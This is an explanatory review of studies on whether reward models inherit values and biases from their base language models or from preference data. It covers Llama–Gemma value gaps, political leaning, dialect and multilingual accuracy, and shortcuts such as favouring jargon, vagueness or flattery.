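To test the measure, the researchers trained a bias into a language model and checked whether they could detect it. They trained Gemma 2 2B for 50 passes over 360 prompt-answer pairs, in which each answer was one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The altered model then answered each of nine test prompts with one of the ten words. The researchers compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate measures.

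When the test prompts had the same chat format as the training data, four of the measures, including MWLR, ranked all ten words in their top ten. When the format was different, MWLR and a measure that uses only the altered model's probability as the weight did best. The researchers chose MWLR because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking. The test shows that MWLR can detect a large bias in a few words, but natural differences between model families are likely to be subtler and spread over more words.

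When MWLR was used to compare the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, among the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, and the asterisks that mark bold text scored lowest. The measure was not set up to look for agency or communion, so the contrast is among the largest between these two models, at least for this question.

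The researchers then paired every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The pairings used one prompt and two words that earlier results had already singled out. They also involved only ten language models, so they amount to far fewer than 21 independent confirmations. They do show that the contrast holds across both families and isn't limited to the smallest models.

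The gap between the two words also widened with model size, which Christian and colleagues take as a sign that the difference grows. Against the same Llama 3.2 3B model, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 with Gemma 2 2B to 0.83 with Gemma 2 9B and 1.29 with Gemma 2 27B. Llama's probability for "Freedom" is the same in all three comparisons, so the score must have risen because the larger Gemma models give the word less probability. That may be only because they put more probability on their first answer, which leaves less for every other word.

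The contrast is relative. "Love" scored −0.64 in the comparison between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 27B. If Gemma answers "Love" almost every time, that score implies that Llama does so roughly 40% of the time.

### Other explanations for the gap

All of these measurements use single words, while real policies answer in sentences and paragraphs. A reward model that ranks "freedom" above "friendship" might prefer an answer that encourages someone to take a job abroad, far from their family, but neither study tested such answers. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can ask, but say that their results held across 54 prompts and that the 2025 study had found similar patterns in longer answers.

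There is little evidence from longer answers. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the "greatest thing" question, it found short strings containing "LIFE" and "LOVE". But they describe these searches only for the reward model from Gemma 2 2B, so the results can't show whether the gap between families persists in longer text.

Another part of the 2025 study provides contrary evidence. The ten reward models ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, many with multi-word names. Five reward models, at least three of which had a Llama base, ranked "unconditional love" first. This result covers only the top item, so the families could still differ further down the list.

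Another difficulty is that three of the four Gemma-based reward models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Size could therefore explain a difference between the two groups. The researchers have a better answer to this difficulty, because the pair from Ray2333 is close in size, at 2 and 3 billion parameters, and the contrast appeared at every size covered in the log-probability comparisons.

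The ten reward models are also not fully independent of one another. Skywork built three of them, Ray2333 three and nicolinho two. Two of the Gemma-based models are successive versions of the same Skywork model, and Ray2333's models were trained partly on Skywork's preference data. If reward models in the same family share data or weights, their agreement may have little to do with the base model. The statistical analysis accounts for each reward model answering many prompts, but not for similarities between the reward models.

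Comparing Ray2333's models with each other avoids some of this, because they share a developer and preference data. However, Ray2333's method keeps the language model's original output layer and adds a penalty that preserves its ability to write text. Christian and colleagues point out that this may also preserve more of the base model's biases. The best-known example, "love" against "freedom", may therefore overstate what ordinary reward models inherit.

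The match between log-probabilities and reward scores is a correlation. The probability of "love" depends on the hidden state before the answer, while the reward score depends on the hidden state after it. Both states come from the same pretrained network, which makes a common origin plausible but doesn't prove it. The claim that the difference begins in pretraining rests on only one pair of pretrained models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. Llama and Gemma differ in training text, architecture and training method, so even a difference that is certainly present after pretraining can't be attributed to the text.

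To address these doubts, the researchers mainly rely on reward models they trained themselves, varying the base model while keeping the data and method the same. They also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who followed value trade-offs in language models through RLHF and also found that the base model had a lasting effect. The results from the released reward models alone make inheritance plausible, and the case is much stronger for agency and communion than for most of the moral foundations.

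### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinion surveys to study values with full sentences. Elle also co-authored the 2026 study on inherited values. Seven released reward models scored every answer option for 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle converted the scores for each question into shares that add up to 100%, so two options scored 1 and 0 would get shares of 73% and 27%. The study then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups, measuring alignment from 0 (the greatest possible mismatch) to 1 (a perfect match).

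How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, which records people's conversations with language models, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. A reward model can have high alignment without representing opinions well. If it gives every option nearly the same score, the shares it assigns them will be nearly equal, and so fairly close to the answers of any divided population.

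The order of the groups was more consistent. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, so a group that one model matched well was usually matched well by the others. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Agreement on the order was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), lower for education (0.42), and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05).

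Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a group in the prompt or by asking for an answer from that group's point of view. This had little effect, and most of the models matched the target groups better without the added text.

Elle trained no reward models, and the seven it studied differ in preference data and training method as well as base model, so the results can't show that reward models inherit values from their base models. If anything, the groups rank in a similar order across quite different base models, which suggests a shared cause. The base models may all have learned from similar text, or the preference data may be alike. The measure could also contribute, since groups whose answers are evenly divided may be easier for any reward model to match.

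One comparison in the study does provide weak evidence that the base model matters. Three of the reward models came from the OpenAssistant project. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes, the two built from Pythia, a family of pretrained models, tended to choose the answer "unknown", while the one built from DeBERTa, a smaller and older kind of language model, tended to choose the stereotyped answer. But OpenAssistant released these reward models as separate versions, and their preference data may also have differed.

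## How much preference data does it take to remove inherited values?

In the main controlled experiment on this question, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference in values between the Llama and Gemma reward models. The same amount of data did not close the gap with the Qwen reward models.

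### Two base models, the same training

The researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical settings for both. They trained one pair of models on Skywork's preference data, which contains about 77,000 comparisons. They trained other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 examples from Unified Feedback, a collection of about 850,000 that doesn't overlap with Skywork's. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary to track the ranks of agency and communion words during training.

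In the Skywork runs, on the question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and remained until the end of training. Since the two models had the same data and training method, the gap is inheritance in the strict sense.

The first checkpoint is at step 1,000, after 16,000 preference pairs at 16 per step. Nobody measured the gap earlier, and a measurement at step zero would mean little because the scalar head is randomly initialized. The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, before the models had seen every pair once.

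This plateau could come from the training setup, so it doesn't establish a limit on what preference data can do. The second half of the run repeats pairs from the first, and many of these have little further effect. If the learning rate fell during the run, as it does in many training recipes, that would also flatten the curves.

Individual words kept changing rank after the group ranks had settled. At step 4,000, the Llama-based model's ranking of all tokens had a Kendall's τ of about 0.75 with its final ranking, so about one in eight pairs of tokens still had to swap order. Between the first and last checkpoints, the two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data were therefore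 not simply pushing both models towards agency or both towards communion.

The gap concerns whole groups of words and may look different among the highest-scoring words, where it matters most for a policy. The final Llama-based model gave its highest score to "groot", followed by "LOVE" and ".SUCCESS". The Gemma-based model scored "Wonder", "sonder" and "Possibility" highest. The contrast between "freedom" and "love" does not appear in either model's top five tokens.

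### How firm is the figure of 100,000?

The quantity of preference data affected the final gap between Llama and Gemma, but its source made little difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 pairs or more appear necessary to mitigate the gap. In their abstract, they describe the inherited difference in these same runs as "surprisingly durable".

How durable the Llama–Gemma difference looks depends on how much preference data a developer has. Skywork's full dataset, which several leading open reward models used, has fewer than 100,000 pairs, and the difference remained after two passes through it. But the later Skywork-Reward-V2 project trained its main models on 26 million pairs. If the trend from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs continued, a dataset of that size would leave little of the difference.

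The threshold is rough because only one of these runs, with 106,000 pairs, used more than 100,000. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of more data from that of more training. Each combination of base model, data source and quantity also has only one plotted result, so some of the variation may come from the random seed.

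The Qwen runs make it even harder to give a general figure. A reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. When it was trained on Skywork's data, its distance from the others did not narrow and may have widened, and its gap with Llama remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback. Christian and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory, and more data might still close the gap.

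The Qwen result fits the idea that preference data underspecify how much weight agency should get relative to communion. But underspecification doesn't explain why Llama and Gemma converged when trained on the same data. The number of preference pairs needed evidently depends on the base models, and nobody can yet predict it for a new base model.

### A gap after 630,000 pairs

The Ray2333 reward models, the pair that ranked "love" and "freedom" first, were trained on far more data, first a mixture of about 632,000 open preference pairs and then Skywork's. Christian and colleagues still found a large gap between them on both agency and communion.

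Their training method is a possible reason. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, set out to stop a randomly initialized head from distorting the base model's hidden states. They keep the original output layer beside the new scalar head, give both layers the same hidden states as input, and train the network on a combined loss:

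total loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss.

The reward loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, and α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss for each pair is

text loss = −log σ(β · log π(preferred answer | prompt)),

where π is the probability that the original output layer gives to the answer and β is a constant. This loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for producing text while they also become useful for scoring it.

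The method was designed to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data, and it works well for that. It raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 pairs from 73.4% to 79.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On new pairs from the same collection as the training data, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%.

Yang and colleagues trained a head on a frozen Gemma model and measured its accuracy on new pairs from the training collection. Accuracy was 63.9% with 40,000 training pairs and 63.8% with 400,000. An ordinary reward model improved from 68.8% to 72.1% with the same increase. Ten times as much data helped only when training could change the hidden states, so a method that restrains those changes might also make additional data less effective at shifting an inherited value.

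The text loss is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, because hidden states that must still support text generation may preserve the difference between Llama's and Gemma's word probabilities. The restraint is only indirect, since the recommended text loss raises the probability of the dataset's preferred answers and has no term that compares the network with its original version.

The Ray2333 models differ from the ones Christian and colleagues trained in preference data and training stages as well as in the text loss, so comparing them can't show whether the text loss is responsible for the gap. Yang and colleagues did not measure values. A direct test would train the same two base models on the same 632,000 pairs twice, once with the text loss and once with α set to zero. If the gap closed only in the second case, the text loss would be responsible. If it stayed open in both, 632,000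 pairs would not be enough to close it.

### What larger experiments could settle

All of Christian and colleagues' own runs used low-rank adapters, which restrict how training can change the network. The gap that remained on Skywork's data may therefore have persisted because the adapters could not make the necessary change, or because nothing in the preference data favored it. Full fine-tuning on the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If it closed the gap, the adapters were preserving the base model's values. Otherwise, the data would be the more likely explanation.

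The models are also small, with 2 and 3 billion parameters. If the gap between Llama and Gemma really widens with model size, larger reward models may start further apart and need more data. But they may also learn more from each pair. Christian and colleagues suggest the effects of model size and data quantity for further work.

A first test could use existing models, without training new ones. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B were trained on the same preference data, which had about 245 times as many pairs as the largest controlled run. Scoring the agency and communion words with both models would show whether a gap remains after training on that much data, though this Qwen model is newer than the one in the controlled runs.

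The test's use of one-word answers may also overstate how much of the base model's influence remains in practice. Fine-tuning changes a network most for inputs like its training data, so preference training may change a reward model's judgment of full-length answers more than its ranking of isolated words. The training curves also come from a single question and cover two dimensions of value, and Christian and colleagues warn that removing differences along many dimensions at once may take more data.

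### Pretraining or instruction tuning?

The controlled runs start from instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show where the inherited values came from. The pretrained versions show a matching contrast, which suggests that the values predate instruction tuning, but this is only a correlation in one pair of models.

A stronger design finetunes each pretrained model on both its own instruction data and the other's. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two language models with public training data, using three random seeds for each combination. It measured 32 cognitive biases. In the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, and one of the two versions of the question first mentions 74%. The bias score compares the answers to the two versions and ranges from −1 to 1.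 A positive score means the model shows the bias in the same direction as people typically do.

The researchers chose these two models because their original instruction-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. The table gives the scores for the certainty effect (a preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
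|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

After the swap, most OLMo models kept their negative scores on the certainty effect and on belief bias with valid arguments, and most T5 models kept their positive ones. The pretrained models had shown little or no bias in these tests, so instruction tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction depended on the pretrained model. A developer who tested only the pretrained version would have missed this bias.

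Across all 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. The separation was modest. On a measure that runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Some bias scores also varied considerably with the random seed.

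Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so low-rank adapters can't fully explain it. But the study measured cognitive biases rather than values, none of the models is a reward model, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data.

*Value Drifts* (2025) gives instruction tuning a larger role. It tracked language models' stances through later training and found that instruction tuning sets values that persist. Widely used preference datasets hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. Synthetic pairs whose answers differed more in values could override those set by instruction tuning. A large dataset may therefore contain few pairs whose answers differ on a particular value, which is another reason to doubt that any fixed number of pairs is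 enough.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a forum post from the research programme MATS, tracked the ranking of 265 values through the training of Olmo-3-7B. The ranking changed most during instruction tuning and preference training, and little during the final reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during instruction tuning and fell again during preference training. Many of the values were closely tied to refusing requests, so a change in how readily the model refuses could have moved much of the ranking. The result still shows that preference training can change a model's values considerably when its data contain a strong enough signal.

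These findings are compatible with an origin in pretraining, because instruction tuning can change two models substantially without changing the difference between them. Suppose two models start 10 points apart on some value and the same instruction data raise both by 20. They still end up 10 points apart, and that difference comes from pretraining, even though instruction tuning moved each model further than that. To settle the question for reward models, researchers would have to swap the instruction data between Llama and Gemma, as Itzhak and colleagues did with OLMo and T5, and then train reward models from all four versions on the same preference pairs.

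### The same persistence in policies

Studies of policies support the same conclusion. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) tested how models balance honesty against kindness. In one story, a person asks an expert how their cake tasted. The model is told how many stars the expert would give the cake and picks the expert's reply from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to informing the listener, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

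Policies were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets with two algorithms, for eight combinations in total. With every dataset and algorithm, the Qwen policy gave more weight to information than the Llama policy. One dataset also raised that weight in both models. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the gap between the two models mostly remained afterward, much as it did with the reward models.

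The one exception was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. All four policies trained with it ended up projecting about the same balance between honesty and kindness. They had learned from the same reward model, which may have made them more alike. Murthy and colleagues also note that they first tuned every model on the preferred answers, which may have reduced the differences between base models.

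Their results are a reason not to describe a model family as generally warm or generally individualistic. The Qwen policies gave somewhat less weight to the listener's feelings than the Llama policies did, but the Qwen-based reward model favoured communion words. The models differ in size and the tests measure different things, but a preference for words about relationships evidently does not necessarily make a model more considerate.

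In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied a dialect bias that developers would certainly want to remove. They gave language models the same message in African American English and in Standard American English, then compared the probabilities of words describing the speaker, such as "brilliant". Llama 3 8B associated African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. Three methods of preference training on helpfulness and harmlessness data left this pattern largely intact. It also persisted when they used other datasets or made three passes through the data instead of one.

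Instruction tuning before preference training made the bias harder to change. In the comparison of messages with the same meaning, preference training moved the trait scores by 0.175 on average when it started from the pretrained model, but by only 0.053 after instruction tuning. If reward models behave similarly, the usual practice of building them from instruction-tuned models would make inherited values harder to remove.

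Barnhart and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, and their preference data were not about dialect, so there was little reason to expect the training to remove this bias. They also examined Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which had undergone much longer training. Meta's training had reduced the differences in dialect associations between favourable, neutral and unfavourable traits, but it had also shifted nearly all the traits towards Standard American English.

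## Which weaknesses come from the base model, and which from the preference data?

A weakness in a reward model can come from its base model, its preference data or both. To test whether the weakness is inherited from the base model, researchers vary the base model and keep the preference data fixed. They can also train one base model on different preference datasets. If the weakness varies in one or both experiments, the factor that researchers changed contributes to it. If it varies in neither, every base model or every dataset may share the cause.

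Christian and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison for value gaps. For most other weaknesses, researchers have run only one or neither.

| Weakness | Base model varied alone? | Preference data varied alone? | Source the comparisons support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the worse answer on standard tests | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Lower accuracy outside English | No | No | Unknown |
| Lower accuracy on African American English | No | No | Unknown |
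| Left-leaning political scores | Only in size | Yes | Strength depends partly on the base model; origin unknown |
| Liking for jargon and vague answers | Yes, but reported only as an average | Yes | Data can change it; origin partly unknown |
| Favouring answers from particular chatbots | Only in size | Yes | Preference data |

### Accuracy on RewardBench

Most evidence on accuracy comes from RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The prompts fall into four categories: easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies. Of the reasoning prompts, 69% are about code and the rest are about mathematics.

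RewardBench is an old test, from 2024. Nearly all reward models score 90% to 95% on its easy chat prompts, so these scores barely distinguish them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) note in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that scores dropped markedly on RewardBench 2, the successor, which leaves out prompts similar to those in common training data.

Ahrabian and colleagues used RewardBench for the largest comparison of base models so far. They trained reward models from 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2. A learning rate that suits one model can spoil the training of another, so they searched for the best rate for each model. They then sorted the models into three groups by size and compared each one with the Llama 3 model in its group.

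Replacing the Llama model with the best base model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14% in relative terms (a 10% gain on a score of 70 is 7 points). Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently did better than their Llama counterparts, although half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time used a Llama 3 model. Gaps between base models appeared both with the Bradley-Terry loss and with a regression method, where the reward model predicts people's ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity, then combines them into one score.

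Reward models inherit these differences from their base models, but the differences don't establish a lasting order among the families. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which used a far larger dataset, the Llama-based reward model did better than the Qwen-based one of the same size. That project also used a newer Qwen model and different tests. Still, the best base model for a small dataset may not be the best for a large one. Preference data also affect accuracy, which human filtering improved in the same project.

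More capable base models tended to make better reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores with results on 33 common benchmarks and found several correlations of 0.8 or more. The most consistent was with ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. This fits the idea that a reward model can't rank answers well if its base model can't understand them. But the largest of the 40 models has about twenty times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models do better on most tests, so size alone may explain part of the correlations.

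The correlations also help only a little in choosing a base model, because a benchmark can rank 40 models in roughly the right order and still misplace the best few. Ahrabian and colleagues got better predictions by combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters. For the top five to ten models, their predicted list overlapped with the actual one 18% more, on average, than a list based on the single most correlated benchmark.

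They also estimated what kinds of text each model had seen in pretraining, using the probabilities it gave to samples of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. Adding these estimates to the predictors cut the average prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests that pretraining text matters for reward models, but ten predictors can easily fit noise when there are only 40 models. A model may also give a text high probability because it is a better model rather than because it has seen more of that kind of text.

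The category scores of reward models built from different Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints show more precisely where some skills come from. One of these checkpoints, Hermes 3, is another developer's version that went through both instruction tuning and preference training.

| Starting checkpoint | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
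| Tülu 3, instruction-tuned | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3, final | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

The reward model built on the pretrained version did little better than guessing on hard chat and got more than a third of the safety questions wrong, even after training on the HelpSteer2 preference data. Instruction tuning the base model before that training raised the score by 17 points on hard chat and 20 on safety. A reward model's weakness on safety questions can therefore come from its base model's lack of instruction tuning rather than from pretraining text.

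The reasoning score followed a different pattern, rising almost 7 points with instruction tuning but falling slightly below the pretrained version's by the end of Tülu 3's training. This surprised Ahrabian and colleagues, because the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. They suggest that later training aimed at human preferences may weaken other abilities, and point out that most of the reasoning questions test code. They could not establish the cause because so few checkpoints are public.

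### Other languages and dialects

Reward models do worse outside English, but the existing comparisons can't show whether the base model or the preference data causes this. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages for *M-RewardBench* and tested 25 models on it. Scalar reward models scored more than 8% lower on average than in English, and the worst scored more than 13% lower. Ordinary language models prompted to judge, which Gureja and colleagues call generative reward models, scored only 3% lower on average. Many of these judges were much larger than the scalar reward models, so the difference may not be due to the type of evaluator.

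All the models tended to do better in languages with more text available for training. Pretraining could explain this pattern, but so could the preference data, which are mostly English and also include few examples in languages with little text on the web.

Two of the scalar reward models are weak in different languages. The one built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.3% in Greek and 72.9% in Hindi but only 64.0% in Hebrew. The one built from Qwen 2 7B scored 70.3% in Hebrew but only 60.5% in Greek and 60.9% in Hindi. If both learned mainly from English preference data, their base models are the more likely source of this contrast. But the two reward models also differ in preference data and training method, so the comparison only suggests this explanation. Researchers could test it by training both base models on the same English preference pairs to see whether the pattern remains, then adding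 Greek and Hebrew pairs to see how much of it disappears.

Part of the gap also comes from the test. Gureja and colleagues found that scores rose by 1% to 3% when they used a better translation system, so a reward model may have chosen some wrong answers because the translation was poor.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness within English. They removed the coding questions from RewardBench and used grammar and pronunciation rules to rewrite the remaining 1,843 examples in African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten examples, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. InternLM's reward models with 1.8 billion and 20 billion parameters both lost 4 points, so a larger model doesn't necessarily remove the gap.

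Small changes in grammar sometimes reversed a safety judgement. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers in African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English. This result is less certain, because the rewritten text can sound artificial. In an earlier check of the pronunciation rules, speakers of the dialect rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, and slightly more models preferred the African American English version than the mainstream one. But those texts were mostly social media posts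 without a prompt, unlike the answers that reward models normally score. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem than the difference in scores.

Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference data, which they offer as a partial explanation for reward models' weakness on the dialect. They also mention racial biases from pretraining. The 17 reward models differ in base model, preference data and training method, so the study shows that the weakness is widespread but not where it starts. Reward models may inherit some of it from their base models, since Barnhart and colleagues found that a language model's associations with the dialect largely survived preference training. Adding African American English to the preference data while keeping the base model fixed would show how much of the weakness comes from the lack of it.

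### Political leaning

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), all three released reward models tested gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. The study used 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair on one topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements, with instructions to match them in style and length.

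Such a leaning could reflect the opinions of the people who labelled the preference data. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models on pairs in which the preferred answer was true and the rejected one false. The four datasets covered common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The base models were three Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and base model, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements, and the leaning usually grew with model size.

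Fulay and colleagues looked for two possible causes of the political leaning in the data. The first was political content, which made up about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training, and the leaning still appeared. The second was wording. If words such as "not" were more common in both false answers and right-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to penalize those words and so score right-leaning statements lower. They tested this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. Its results resembled those of the reward models on the facts written by language models, but not on the other three datasets. They did not determine the source of the leaning.

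The leaning appeared with four quite different datasets, so it probably doesn't come from a peculiarity of one of them. It could come from Pythia's pretraining or from something all the truthfulness datasets have in common. The increase with size is partly inherited in the strict sense, because the larger and smaller reward models learned from the same pairs. But the study did not compare Pythia with another model family or, as a control, train Pythia on pairs unrelated to truth, such as pairs that favor shorter sentences. If the leaning also appeared in that control, truthfulness data would not be necessary to produce it.

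The leaning also depended on the topic. Left-leaning statements had the greatest advantage on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the reward models may draw on knowledge from pretraining about which issues are politicized. Left-leaning statements on climate may also be more likely to agree with the science, so a reward model trained to prefer true statements could favour them for that reason, though this explanation works less well for labour unions.

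Later research on language models links their political stances to both pretraining and subsequent training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it analysed. Across policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated at 0.91 with those of the pretrained OLMo 3 model. After instruction tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in its instruction data. The paper concludes that the match already exists after pretraining.

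*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that chat models often lean further left than the pretrained models they come from. It cautions that pretrained models often ignore instructions or give incoherent answers, so their leanings are hard to measure and may look weaker than they are. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that pretrained models start further right and move left during later training.

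These results can all be true, because a correlation across issues doesn't measure how far left a model leans overall. If later training moved a model the same distance to the left on every issue, the correlation between its positions and the pretraining data would stay the same. Pretraining could therefore determine which issues a model is relatively left-leaning on, while later training shifts all its positions. Neither of the 2025 studies tested reward models, and nobody has yet trained reward models from several families on the same data to compare their politics.

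### Shortcuts learned from preference data

Preference data can teach a reward model to reward features that often accompany good answers but don't make an answer good. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the majority choice served as the standard.

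The study used four reward models, two built from Gemma 2 models and two from Llama 3 models, all trained on the same Skywork data. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. For lists, they differed in only about 15%, because people also liked lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 training examples. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model trained on these data can therefore lower its loss by rewarding lists and, to a smaller extent, jargon.

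To change the data without changing the base model, researchers created new pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further on them. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the correction went too far. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the new pairs did not noticeably reduce general accuracy.

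This experiment shows that preference data can weaken a bias toward jargon or vagueness. It doesn't prove that the original preference data caused the bias, since new data could also correct one inherited from the base model. Comparing the Gemma-based and Llama-based models would help, but the main results are averages over all four models. Prompted judges built on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured vague answers more than people did, which is another reason to doubt that Skywork's data are the only cause. None of these judges was trained as a reward model on Skywork's data, though their developers may have used preference data with similar patterns.

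Verhoeven and colleagues provide clearer evidence that some shortcuts come from the data. They wanted to know which preference pairs a reward model gets right only if it has seen them in training. For each of two datasets, they trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B on overlapping samples. Every pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from that of the other five. They then calculated

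memorization = P(labelled choice, pair seen in training) − P(labelled choice, pair not seen),

where each term is the average probability that the reward models gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose someone preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If the reward models trained on that pair give the choice a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.3, memorization is 0.6. The large difference suggests that the pair is an exception to what the reward models have learned from the rest of the data.

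In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the reward models' performance depended most on which language model had written the answer. The reward models were not given its name but could detect its style. They learned to predict that answers from some models would win, and had to memorize the cases in which those answers lost.

In the other dataset, Community, the same language model wrote all the candidate answers at each turn, so this shortcut wasn't available, but the reward models learned a different one. They did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a separate round of recruitment. The reward models had apparently memorized something about that group's prompts and choices.

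The base model was the same for both datasets, so the difference between these shortcuts comes from the data. The study also found broader biases that could come from either the base model or the data. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour longer answers and answers that complied with the request, and they had to memorize pairs in which a person had preferred a short answer or a refusal. Both datasets may reward length and compliance, but Llama may also represent these features in a way that makes them easy to learn. A larger Llama model gave similar results, and the study did not test another model family.

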